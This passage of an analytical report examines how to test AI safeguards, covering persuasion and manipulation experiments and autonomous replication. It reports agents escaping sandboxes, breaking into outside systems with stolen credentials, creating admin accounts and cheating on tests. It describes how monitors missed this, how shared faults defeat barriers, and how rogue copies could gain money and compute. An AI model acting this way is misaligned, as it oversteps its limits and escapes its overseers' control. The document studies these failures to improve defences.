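The phrase "superhuman persuasion" also doesn't specify an audience or a topic. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The Indian results differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model was highly effective at changing investment choices, less effective on public policy and least effective on health supplements. A safeguard that looks adequate when tested on British people discussing public policy could therefore fail for Indians making investment choices.

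How long the persuasion must last depends on the harm. A new opinion about a tax has to last until election day to affect the vote, but a fraudster needs the victim to stay convinced only until the bank transfer goes through.

The hardest choice is whether to define the harm as changed beliefs, changed actions or deception. One chatbot might use accurate facts to turn a voter against a tax, while another might lie to a voter without changing the voter's mind. A safeguard that blocks lies would stop only the second chatbot, even though only the first had any influence. The safeguard would therefore succeed if its aim was honesty, but fail if its aim was to limit the influence of AI on elections.

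### From a loose word to a measurement

Social scientists have long had to measure loose concepts such as ideology and democracy. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI researchers borrow the social scientists' method. Researchers start with everything people mean by a word and narrow this to an explicit definition tied to observable things. They then build an instrument, such as a questionnaire with a scoring rule, and use it to take measurements. Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets people without technical training argue about what the test should cover.

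The definition of superhuman persuasion might be "changes strangers' opinions about policy more than professional canvassers do in one typed conversation". The instrument might be a 100-point scale of agreement that people fill in before and after a conversation with either the AI or a canvasser, assigned at random. The measurement is the difference between the two groups' average changes.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Wallach and colleagues list several ways to check it. For example, a valid measure of persuasion should agree with other signs of persuasion, including what people do. In the study of Gemini 3 Pro, these signs disagreed on health and public policy. The Indian participants' existing beliefs strengthened less than other participants' did, but they were more likely to take an action such as giving up part of their bonus.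 They would therefore have seemed harder to influence than the others if the test had measured only beliefs, but easier if it had measured only actions.

People's impressions can also be a poor measure of whether a chatbot deceives them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) fact-checked each conversation and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A safeguard that reduced complaints of dishonesty might therefore leave the amount of dishonesty unchanged.

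### AI against human persuaders

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, shifted opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. These results show that AI can persuade people, but the study included no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI does so better than a human.

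*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some early studies found models at least as persuasive as people, while others found them less persuasive, and attributes much of the variation to context. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could outperform people who had a financial incentive to persuade. But those people were ordinary online workers, and outperforming them is a low standard for "superhuman" persuasion.

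The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues set a much higher one. They covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions before and after a text chat. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants didn't know whether their partner was human. The persuasive AI shifted opinions by about 13 points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

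| Human persuaders | Hourly pay and preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | £12, none | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | £24, three hours of practice | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140, a week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | £30, about eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |

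The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. In the same experiment, they trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. Their own performance improved by about 1 point, which was small enough to be chance.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached group.

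The fourth experiment measured actions. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. On average, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking with a canvasser, and 21.3 pence more after talking with the AI, than after a non-political chat.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than theirs. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

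These results support a fairly narrow sense of "superhuman". In one typed conversation with a stranger about policy, AI persuades people better than trained professionals do, and none of the 275 humans in the first two experiments convincingly beat its average. The results don't show that AI is more persuasive word for word, because the slowed AI only tied. Of the people who began opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, so the AI still failed to win over about half of them.

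Speech, repeated conversations, conversations between friends and decisions with more than £1 at stake remain untested. The models tested are also no longer the newest. Size alone may not add much persuasive power, since Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points. But changing how the same model was trained had a larger effect, so a developer can't assume that its next model will be only slightly more persuasive.

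### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

The easiest safeguard to add is a label telling people that they are dealing with an AI, in the hope that they will be more sceptical. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this.

Trials give little support to the hope that labeling AI-written messages makes them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the effect differed by 0.1 points between the AI-label and no-label groups (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Almost everyone who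 saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. But the interval is consistent with a label removing nearly a fifth of the effect, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a small difference.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a stricter test that used conversations. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. The researchers had decided in advance to call the label ineffective if they could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points, and they did. This is better evidence than failing to find a difference, though a label that cut persuasion by a quarter could also have met their standard. The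 label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking with an AI. At least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, said so afterwards.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if the label said an AI had written them. This is limited evidence that labels help, because people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions directly for this reason, citing earlier evidence that ratings of political content don't reliably track its effect on opinions.

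### Telling people that the AI wants something

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed a third group the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Opinions in this group shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two. Participants also viewed the campaign more negatively and supported stronger penalties against it.

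A much vaguer warning may work about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference, so knowing that a chatbot might have a motive seems to matter more than knowing the details.

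The reduction of one half was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale in the pooled estimate. Both teams measured opinions right after a single conversation, but someone who sees the same warning every day may stop reading it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out. Neither team tested whether warnings make people resist good advice. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but a warning that halved the effect of accurate medical information could do more harm than good.

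The larger limitation is in the threat model, because the researchers controlled what participants saw in both trials. A developer can put a warning in its own app, but a campaign that reaches voters through its own messaging software can leave the warning out, and one that wants to hide its purpose surely will. The trials therefore support a claim about people who use the developer's app, but provide little evidence about people whom a dishonest campaign contacts, who are the main concern in most accounts of political manipulation.

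Training could protect people wherever they encounter AI. One method, inoculation, shows people weakened examples of manipulative tricks in advance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about software that helps users defend themselves against manipulative chatbots, summarises the evidence. In five studies with 7,286 people, inoculation made participants better at recognising emotional manipulation but no better at telling true claims from false ones, unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. A broader analysis of 33 experiments did find better judgement, without general distrust. Most of this evidence comes from posts and other fixed content, so it may not apply to a chatbot that responds to objections. The five studies also show that a training programme could pass a test on spotting manipulation without improving people's judgement of what is true.

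### Why refusing to manipulate may not be enough

A developer can also train its model to refuse to manipulate people, then send it requests for manipulation and count the refusals. That is a reasonable test of whether the model refuses. To find out how much persuasion the refusals prevent, researchers also need to know how persuasive the model is when it isn't manipulating people.

The study by Akbulut and colleagues gives some idea of how such a safeguard could be tested. They follow a common philosophical distinction between rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can examine, and manipulation, which bypasses the person's ability to reason. One group of participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A second group talked with a model that had the same goal but was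 instructed not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's. But the two models did not differ significantly in how well they changed opinions or got people to sign a petition. A safeguard that made the first model behave like the second in these conversations would therefore have removed most of the manipulation but reduced the model's influence little or not at all. Orders to manipulate made some difference elsewhere. In the health conversations, for instance, the first model reversed more people's preferences.

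Some manipulative tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more. The tactics may not have caused these differences, since a model might appeal to guilt because a conversation is already going badly.

AI seems to persuade mostly by presenting facts. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the model was most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, 27% more so than when simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from psychology did worse than that simple instruction. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The number of claims predicted persuasion well across both humans and AI.

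A model can therefore refuse every manipulative request and still outargue a professional. Requiring it to be accurate would make it more honest but might not make it less persuasive, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Limiting the length and speed of its replies would address the apparent source of its advantage, and doing so reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points in the 2026 experiments. But few customers would want a chatbot that takes 90 seconds to write 50 words, and a campaign could make up for the smaller effect by running more conversations.

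Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as requiring transparent goals, so a model that argues honestly while hiding its purpose doesn't fully qualify. But none of the eight tactics they counted covers a hidden purpose. If the concealment is the harm, the developer should test whether the model reveals its purpose when someone asks, which is a much cheaper experiment than measuring opinions.

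### A testable specification and its price

A developer that wants to limit persuasion itself could make the following claim:

*A political campaign with a paid account wants to win support for a British policy without revealing its aim. A red team has 40 hours to find the most persuasive instructions that get past the model's safeguards. British adults recruited online then have one typed conversation, of up to ten turns, with either the model or a professional canvasser. One month later, average support for the policy is less than 1 point higher, out of 100, among people who talked with the model.*

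The claim passes if the entire 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below 1 point. The limit has to be this low because the effects fade. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over humans months later was only 1.5 points, so a model with the same lasting advantage could pass if the limit were 3 points.

The number of people needed depends on how much opinions vary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results imply a standard deviation of about 25 points. To detect a difference of *d* points at 5% significance with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, each group needs:

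n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / d²

For a difference of 1 point, this gives about 9,800 people per group. The claim requires ruling out a 1-point difference rather than detecting one, but if the model and the canvassers are equally persuasive, the same group size gives an 80% chance of passing.

The cost estimates in the table assume that participants earn £12 an hour for a 20-minute session and canvassers earn £140 an hour for 14-minute conversations. These rates and times are close to those in the 2026 experiments.

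| Difference, in points | People per group | Pay for participants | Pay for canvassers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 270 | £2,200 | £8,900 |
| 3 | 1,100 | £8,700 | £36,000 |
| 1 | 9,800 | £78,000 | £320,000 |
| 0.5 | 39,000 | £314,000 | £1.3 million |

The test would therefore cost about £400,000 before fees and staff time if everyone returned after a month. About 69% of participants came back for the later survey in the 2026 experiments, and at that rate the developer would have to start with 14,200 people per group and spend about £580,000. Taking each person's original opinion into account would cut the number of people needed by about half if opinions before the conversation and a month later have a correlation of 0.7.

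Strong safeguards can be tested with fewer people than marginal ones. If the safeguarded model were 3 points less persuasive than a canvasser, and so 4 points below the limit, the test would need about 600 people per group. A model half a point more persuasive than a canvasser would still meet the limit, but the developer would need 39,000 people per group to show this. A large AI company could afford any of these tests, though perhaps not for every model, country and topic.

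Even if a model passes, the test doesn't account for the main economic difference between AI and canvassers. At £140 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs a campaign about £33, and a canvasser can have only one at a time. A model that is only as persuasive as a canvasser can talk with thousands of people at once for much less. If the worry is that a rich campaign could sway an election, the developer should compare changes of opinion per pound spent. By that standard, a model could be superhuman even if it were less persuasive than a canvasser in every conversation. But few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for 14 minutes without being paid, so the experiments may overstate the effect of each conversation.

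An average also doesn't show how many people moved or how far. A difference of 1 point could mean that everyone moved by 1 point or that 2% of people moved by 50. Someone concerned about radicalisation would worry far more about the second, so the developer should publish the distribution too.

### Should persuasion be in a safety framework?

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the company argued that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

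Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would no longer test its models for persuasion before release, and collected reactions to the change. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the decision was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test in advance and is a vaguer threat than weapons or hacking. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states than to the average user. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies no longer addressing a risk just as their models come close to posing it.

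Mowshowitz objects instead that OpenAI considers only persuasion that is "mundane and reversible", while future models may be capable of something worse. The evidence so far fits OpenAI's view of current models, since most of the measured effect disappears within months. But it comes from single conversations with models that are no longer the newest, so it can't rule out what Mowshowitz fears. The argument that persuasion is too hard to test is weaker, because researchers have since compared several companies' models with professionals in controlled experiments, at a cost a developer could easily afford.

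OpenAI has not been able to drop the subject entirely, because the EU's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation. In its legal framework, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing before it, especially against influence operations, which are coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. This is sensible, because such operations depend on fake accounts, volume and coordination, which no laboratory conversation would reveal. But monitoring starts only once people can use the model, and it may miss a chatbot gradually persuading a user in an ordinary conversation.

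By contrast, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. A model reaches the risk threshold for manipulation, which Google DeepMind calls exploratory, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as a likely result. The company recommends only moderate security for such a model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also includes persuasion and manipulation among its seven areas of risk.

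Including a danger in a framework doesn't make its safeguards testable. Google DeepMind doesn't say how large a change counts as "substantial". Its researchers have built evaluations, which King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says the company uses as the basis for testing its models. But King notes that the study measured what the model could do and did not test safeguards on its outputs. The study measured changes in people's preference for an invented food supplement, while the threshold requires severe harm, and there is no published way to convert one into the other.

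European law has a similar gap. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the AI Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, and the Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to test whether a safeguard prevents it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used invented funds and supplements, with small bonuses at stake, and treated manipulative tactics as a harm in themselves. Their results suggest that the number of such tactics is a poor guide to the outcomes the law targets.

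The disagreement is partly about which threat model matters. If the danger is a model that persuades people in individual conversations, Google DeepMind's experiments are the right kind of test. If the danger is a covert campaign of millions of mediocre conversations, OpenAI's monitoring is more relevant. OpenAI could test that monitoring too, by hiring a red team to run a mock influence operation on a harmless topic, with consenting participants, and publishing how many conversations the team completed before the company noticed.

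## Can a safeguard against autonomous replication be tested?

Autonomous replication happens when an AI system obtains a copy of its own weights, gets the computing power and money to run it, and keeps it running without its operator's consent. People would have less trouble recognising this than agreeing on when persuasion becomes harmful. If a developer found its model running on a rented server that nobody at the company had paid for, few people would dispute what had happened. Testing a safeguard is still difficult because the attacker is the model itself. The developer can't release it onto the real internet, and a capable model may notice that a simulated one is fake.

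*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs. METR later used "rogue replication" for cases where no person or organisation controls the copies.

A testable claim also has to specify where the copy runs. An agent might start a second copy on its developer's own machines, which the developer could switch off once it noticed. It might copy only its software to an outside computer and keep using the weights on the developer's servers. The developer could then stop it by cancelling an account. If the agent copies the weights too, the developer can't switch the copy off. If the weights are already public, the agent can download them.

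### Ability, tendency and harm

A developer might say that its model "poses no replication risk" because the model can't replicate, because it wouldn't try, or because a few stray copies would do little damage. Each reason needs its own evidence. A tester can measure ability by telling the model to replicate, but to measure tendency, the tester has to give the model an opportunity to replicate without telling it to.

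AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, measures models' ability to replicate. In introducing it, AISI cites experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy out their own weights, and suggests that models in the wild may be held back by a lack of ability rather than of motivation. But such experiments show only that a model will sometimes do these things under the right conditions, not how often it would in ordinary work.

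A model could also replicate simply to complete a task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that training rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, by whatever means they can find, and quotes METR's finding that agents routinely cheated on its hardest tasks. An agent stuck on a hard task might start extra copies of itself to get more computing power, without caring whether any of them survived. A developer could test for this by giving an agent an impossible task, a limit on computing power and an easy way around it, then counting how often the agent exceeds the limit.

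The harm could range from a persistent spam bot to costly cyber attacks, according to AISI. It depends mostly on how many copies there are and what they can do. METR addressed the number of copies in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), whose conclusions Longterm Wiki reproduces. METR found that rogue agents could get money and chips more easily than it had expected. It calculated that 5% of the market for email fraud in which criminals impersonate a business contact would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also found that agents could buy ordinary retail hardware or rent computing power through shell companies.

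METR concluded that no decisive barrier would prevent rogue agents from reaching a scale equivalent to thousands or millions of human workers. It thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters run by agents with expert cyber skills. METR was arguing that large-scale replication is possible, not that it is likely. Its researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable agents would ever control the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which are powerful data-centre chips.

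The disagreement depends on how long a rogue copy lasts before someone shuts it down. Suppose, as an invented example, that a copy earns $3,000 a month and pays $2,000 a month for computing power, and that a new copy costs $2,000 to set up. Each copy can then afford one new copy every two months. If copies last three months on average, each produces 1.5 others and the population grows. If they last one month, each produces 0.5, and a single escape leads to about two copies in total, counting the original. The safeguard works if it keeps the average lifetime below two months, and cloud companies could test this with decoys. But if agents bought their own hardware and hid it, as METR feared, a copy might last for years.

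### What RepliBench measures

AISI adapted fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering that breaks an unwanted event down into everything that would have to happen first. AISI identified four abilities that a replicating agent would need and broke them down into 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks. It ran the evaluations in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

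| Stage | Example task | Performance of leading models in early tests |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server, past defences of varying strength | Struggled with the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, or pass a simple identity check with fabricated documents | Handled cloud services and cryptocurrency well, but failed the identity check completely |
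| Replicating onto computing power | Set up a copy on another machine that can then do the same | Struggled to set up a robust copy from scratch |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled to keep lasting access |

The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. A model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts would meet that standard. Allowing ten attempts makes sense for opening an account, since an agent that fails can try another company, but not for copying weights if the first failed attempt sets off an alarm.

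Later results show rapid improvement. AISI reports that, on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. AISI stresses that this improvement occurred in controlled, simplified environments, and it still thought replication was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. These appear to be AISI's latest published scores, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

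RepliBench gives stronger evidence that a model can't replicate than that it can. AISI argues that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all would succeed, because the benchmark tests the steps separately. An agent that completes every step might still fail to put them together over several weeks.

Even the argument for clearing a model assumes that the agent can't get around a step it fails. The identity check was the clearest obstacle in the early tests, but AISI expected better image generation to weaken it, and a human accomplice could remove it. An agent that steals computing power also doesn't need an account. Rogue AI Agent Tracker, a website that scores news about such abilities, describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. An AI-driven worm spread through a contained network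 of 33 machines and used captured processors to do its own reasoning, so it didn't need to pass an identity check or earn money.

### Who can test each barrier

At every stage, the agent has to get past a system that a company controls. The table gives one possible test for each stage, with invented pass marks. The decoys in the table are harmless programs that look like a rogue copy from the outside.

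| Stage | Safeguard and owner | Test | Result that would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Limit on outbound data (developer) | A red team with an internal agent's access has two weeks to move out a dummy file as large as the weights | More than 1% of the file leaves |
| Obtaining resources | Identity checks on new customers (payment firm) | With the firm's permission, testers apply for 200 accounts in the names of invented people | The firm opens more than two accounts |
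| Replicating onto computing power | Customer checks and detection of rogue copies (cloud provider) | With the provider's permission, testers start 60 decoys under new accounts | More than three decoys run for a week without an alert |
| Persistence | Shutdown procedure (developer and several cloud providers) | Testers hide 20 decoys across four providers, and the developer raises the alarm | Any decoy is still running after 48 hours |

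A developer can run only the first of these tests alone, though it can also hide decoys in its own data centres to cover copies that never leave the company. Applying to a payment firm under invented names without the firm's permission might be a crime. The shutdown drill needs competing cloud companies, possibly in several countries, to agree on who can order a shutdown and on what evidence. A regulator or industry body would probably have to organise it, and a rogue copy might last longest at the providers that refused to take part.

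The detection test should also count false alarms. Cloud companies have many legitimate customers who run large AI models, so a detector that flagged all of them would find every decoy but be useless. The shutdown drill is limited by its small size. Even if the companies find all 20 decoys, the result is consistent, at the 95% level, with a procedure that misses up to 14% of copies. No drill of this kind covers hardware that an agent has bought for itself.

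### One fault behind four barriers

Suppose each of the four barriers stops 80% of attempts, and that they fail independently. An attempt gets past all of them with probability:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

Now suppose that a shared fault disables all four barriers 5% of the time. For example, they might all rely on the same login system. The probability becomes:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0016 = 0.0515, or about 5.2%

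With the shared fault, 32 times as many attempts get through as would without it, and the fault accounts for almost all the remaining risk. If the company improved the barriers so that each stopped 90% of attempts, the share getting through would fall only to 5.0%. Halving the frequency of the fault would reduce it to 2.7%. Adding a fifth barrier that stopped 80% of attempts and didn't depend on the login system would reduce it to 1.0%.

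Testing the barriers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. If the login system were working during the tests, each barrier would stop 80% of attempts and the company would calculate a risk of 0.16%. Repeating the tests on the same day wouldn't help much, because the fault would be absent from all of them. To find it, testers have to work out what the barriers have in common, deliberately break it, and count how many barriers still work.

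### How OpenAI's isolation failed

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their cyber ability. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with restricted network access. Agents that needed extra software could get it from an internal service that downloaded packages from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. But the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and used the service to get online and exchange messages. About 1,200 agents were involved, all in separate sandboxes, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

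OpenAI used the package service both to keep agents off the internet and to give them software, and it gave many of them the same password for it. Once agents could misuse the service, they could get around the barriers between one another as well as the barrier to the outside world. OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards it uses on released models, to measure what the models could do without them, and was not monitoring the models' reasoning during these tests. Each decision made some sense alone, but together they left the company depending heavily on the sandbox. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs several independent controls.

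The sandbox had already failed, which gave OpenAI better evidence about it than the validation tests did. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff linked a security alert to the cyber tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. After the package service crashed on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, but the agents were good at finding new ones. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

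This was not replication as defined here. The agents broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might have the answers to their test questions. OpenAI describes them taking passwords, code and data. It doesn't describe any agent copying a model's weights, though it doesn't expressly rule that out.

The agents did show some of the other abilities that replication requires. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and created administrator accounts inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access using keys that earlier agents had left behind, although the earlier agents had not copied themselves. A shutdown drill that only counted running copies would miss this leftover access, so testers should also plant spare passwords and accounts and check whether the company removes them. In its cleanup, OpenAI disabled 311 message stores and removed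 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

### How Anthropic's isolation failed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

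In these cases, the test environments were connected to the internet from the start, although the prompts told Claude that it had no access. Irregular, the company that built the environments, and Anthropic had misunderstood each other about internet access. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests or watched the logs during them. The companies probably saw less need to monitor environments they believed were sealed. If so, one mistaken belief weakened both the isolation and the monitoring.

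Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. To publish the package, it needed an email account, which required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a number, then found a free email service that didn't require one. Failing one RepliBench task is therefore not enough to clear a model, because a check that stops it at one company may be absent at another.

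The cases also provide a small, unplanned test of whether outsiders would notice a rogue agent. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

Anthropic says that Claude neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape in the first three cases. In its later assessment of all four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. Isolation did not fail in AISI's separate incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had internet access on purpose and then took unauthorised actions.

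### When a model recognises the test

A model that realises it is in a test can skew the results in either direction. In AISI's early trials, some models noticed that their surroundings were simulated and refused to continue. Others claimed to have finished tasks they had never started. A tester who counted these runs as failures would underestimate what the models could do. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test will also look safer than it is. But a model may instead behave worse in a simulation because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

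Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 opportunities to copy its weights and it never tries. At the 95% level, this is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of the tests and would never try in a test it recognised, only the other 100 are informative, and the true rate could be as high as 3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the developer has learned nothing about what it would do outside a test. The developer also can't be sure how many it recognised, because models don't always mention everything that affects their decisions.

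Even when a model says it is in a simulation, the statement may not explain its behaviour. Mythos 5 said this repeatedly in its written reasoning, and Anthropic's first account accepted it. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with stronger clues that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue, and regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed.

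This biased reasoning can also defeat other safeguards. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The model's caution and this monitor are therefore not independent barriers, since the same false belief disables both. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

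Anthropic also built a simulation of the incident to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This could mean that they would be careful on the real internet, or that they could justify harmful actions there by wrongly concluding that it is simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about drawing either conclusion.

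One good outcome in the real world isn't much better evidence. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, which the company initially found encouraging. But when Anthropic reran the incident from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing the barriers instead of the model's intentions. If human red-teamers try to get a dummy file past the limit on outbound data, the result doesn't depend on whether a model knows it is being tested. But the red team has to be at least as capable as the model, and few companies could hire a human team that works like 1,200 agents sharing their discoveries for days. OpenAI is investing in using its own models to attack its isolation continuously. This addresses the difference in scale but partly brings back the original problem, because a model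 might hold back when attacking a barrier meant to contain it.

### Should developers track replication now?

OpenAI still treats autonomous replication as a research topic and has set no threshold for it. The best argument for this is that a premature threshold can be expensive and wrong, like the replication trigger Anthropic dropped. METR, which did much to define the threat, has also given a specific replication threshold lower priority, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. It is concentrating on general autonomy and the ability to adapt. This is reasonable because an agent that can't handle unexpected problems is unlikely to survive alone for long.

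Replication is worth tracking now because it may be very hard to reverse. AISI makes this point and wants better safeguards and early warning systems before the abilities fully emerge. If a developer waits for a convincing demonstration, there may already be a copy it can't switch off. Governments have also treated the danger as serious enough for a threshold. METR notes that at the Seoul summit, 27 countries included autonomous replication among the abilities that could pose severe risks without safeguards.

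The argument for waiting has weakened since OpenAI published its framework in April 2025. RepliBench shows that testers can measure many of the necessary abilities, even if they can't yet test the whole sequence realistically. The 2026 incidents show that models can get past isolation that their developer had tested. The incidents don't show that any model tends to replicate, but a developer can set a threshold for an ability without knowing whether a model tends to use it, as developers already do for biological weapons.

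A replication threshold would also be less of a burden on OpenAI now than it would have been in 2025. Since the incident, the company has been building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and tightening control over its weights. The threshold would require much the same protections.

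## How does an auditor find out whether a safeguard is working?

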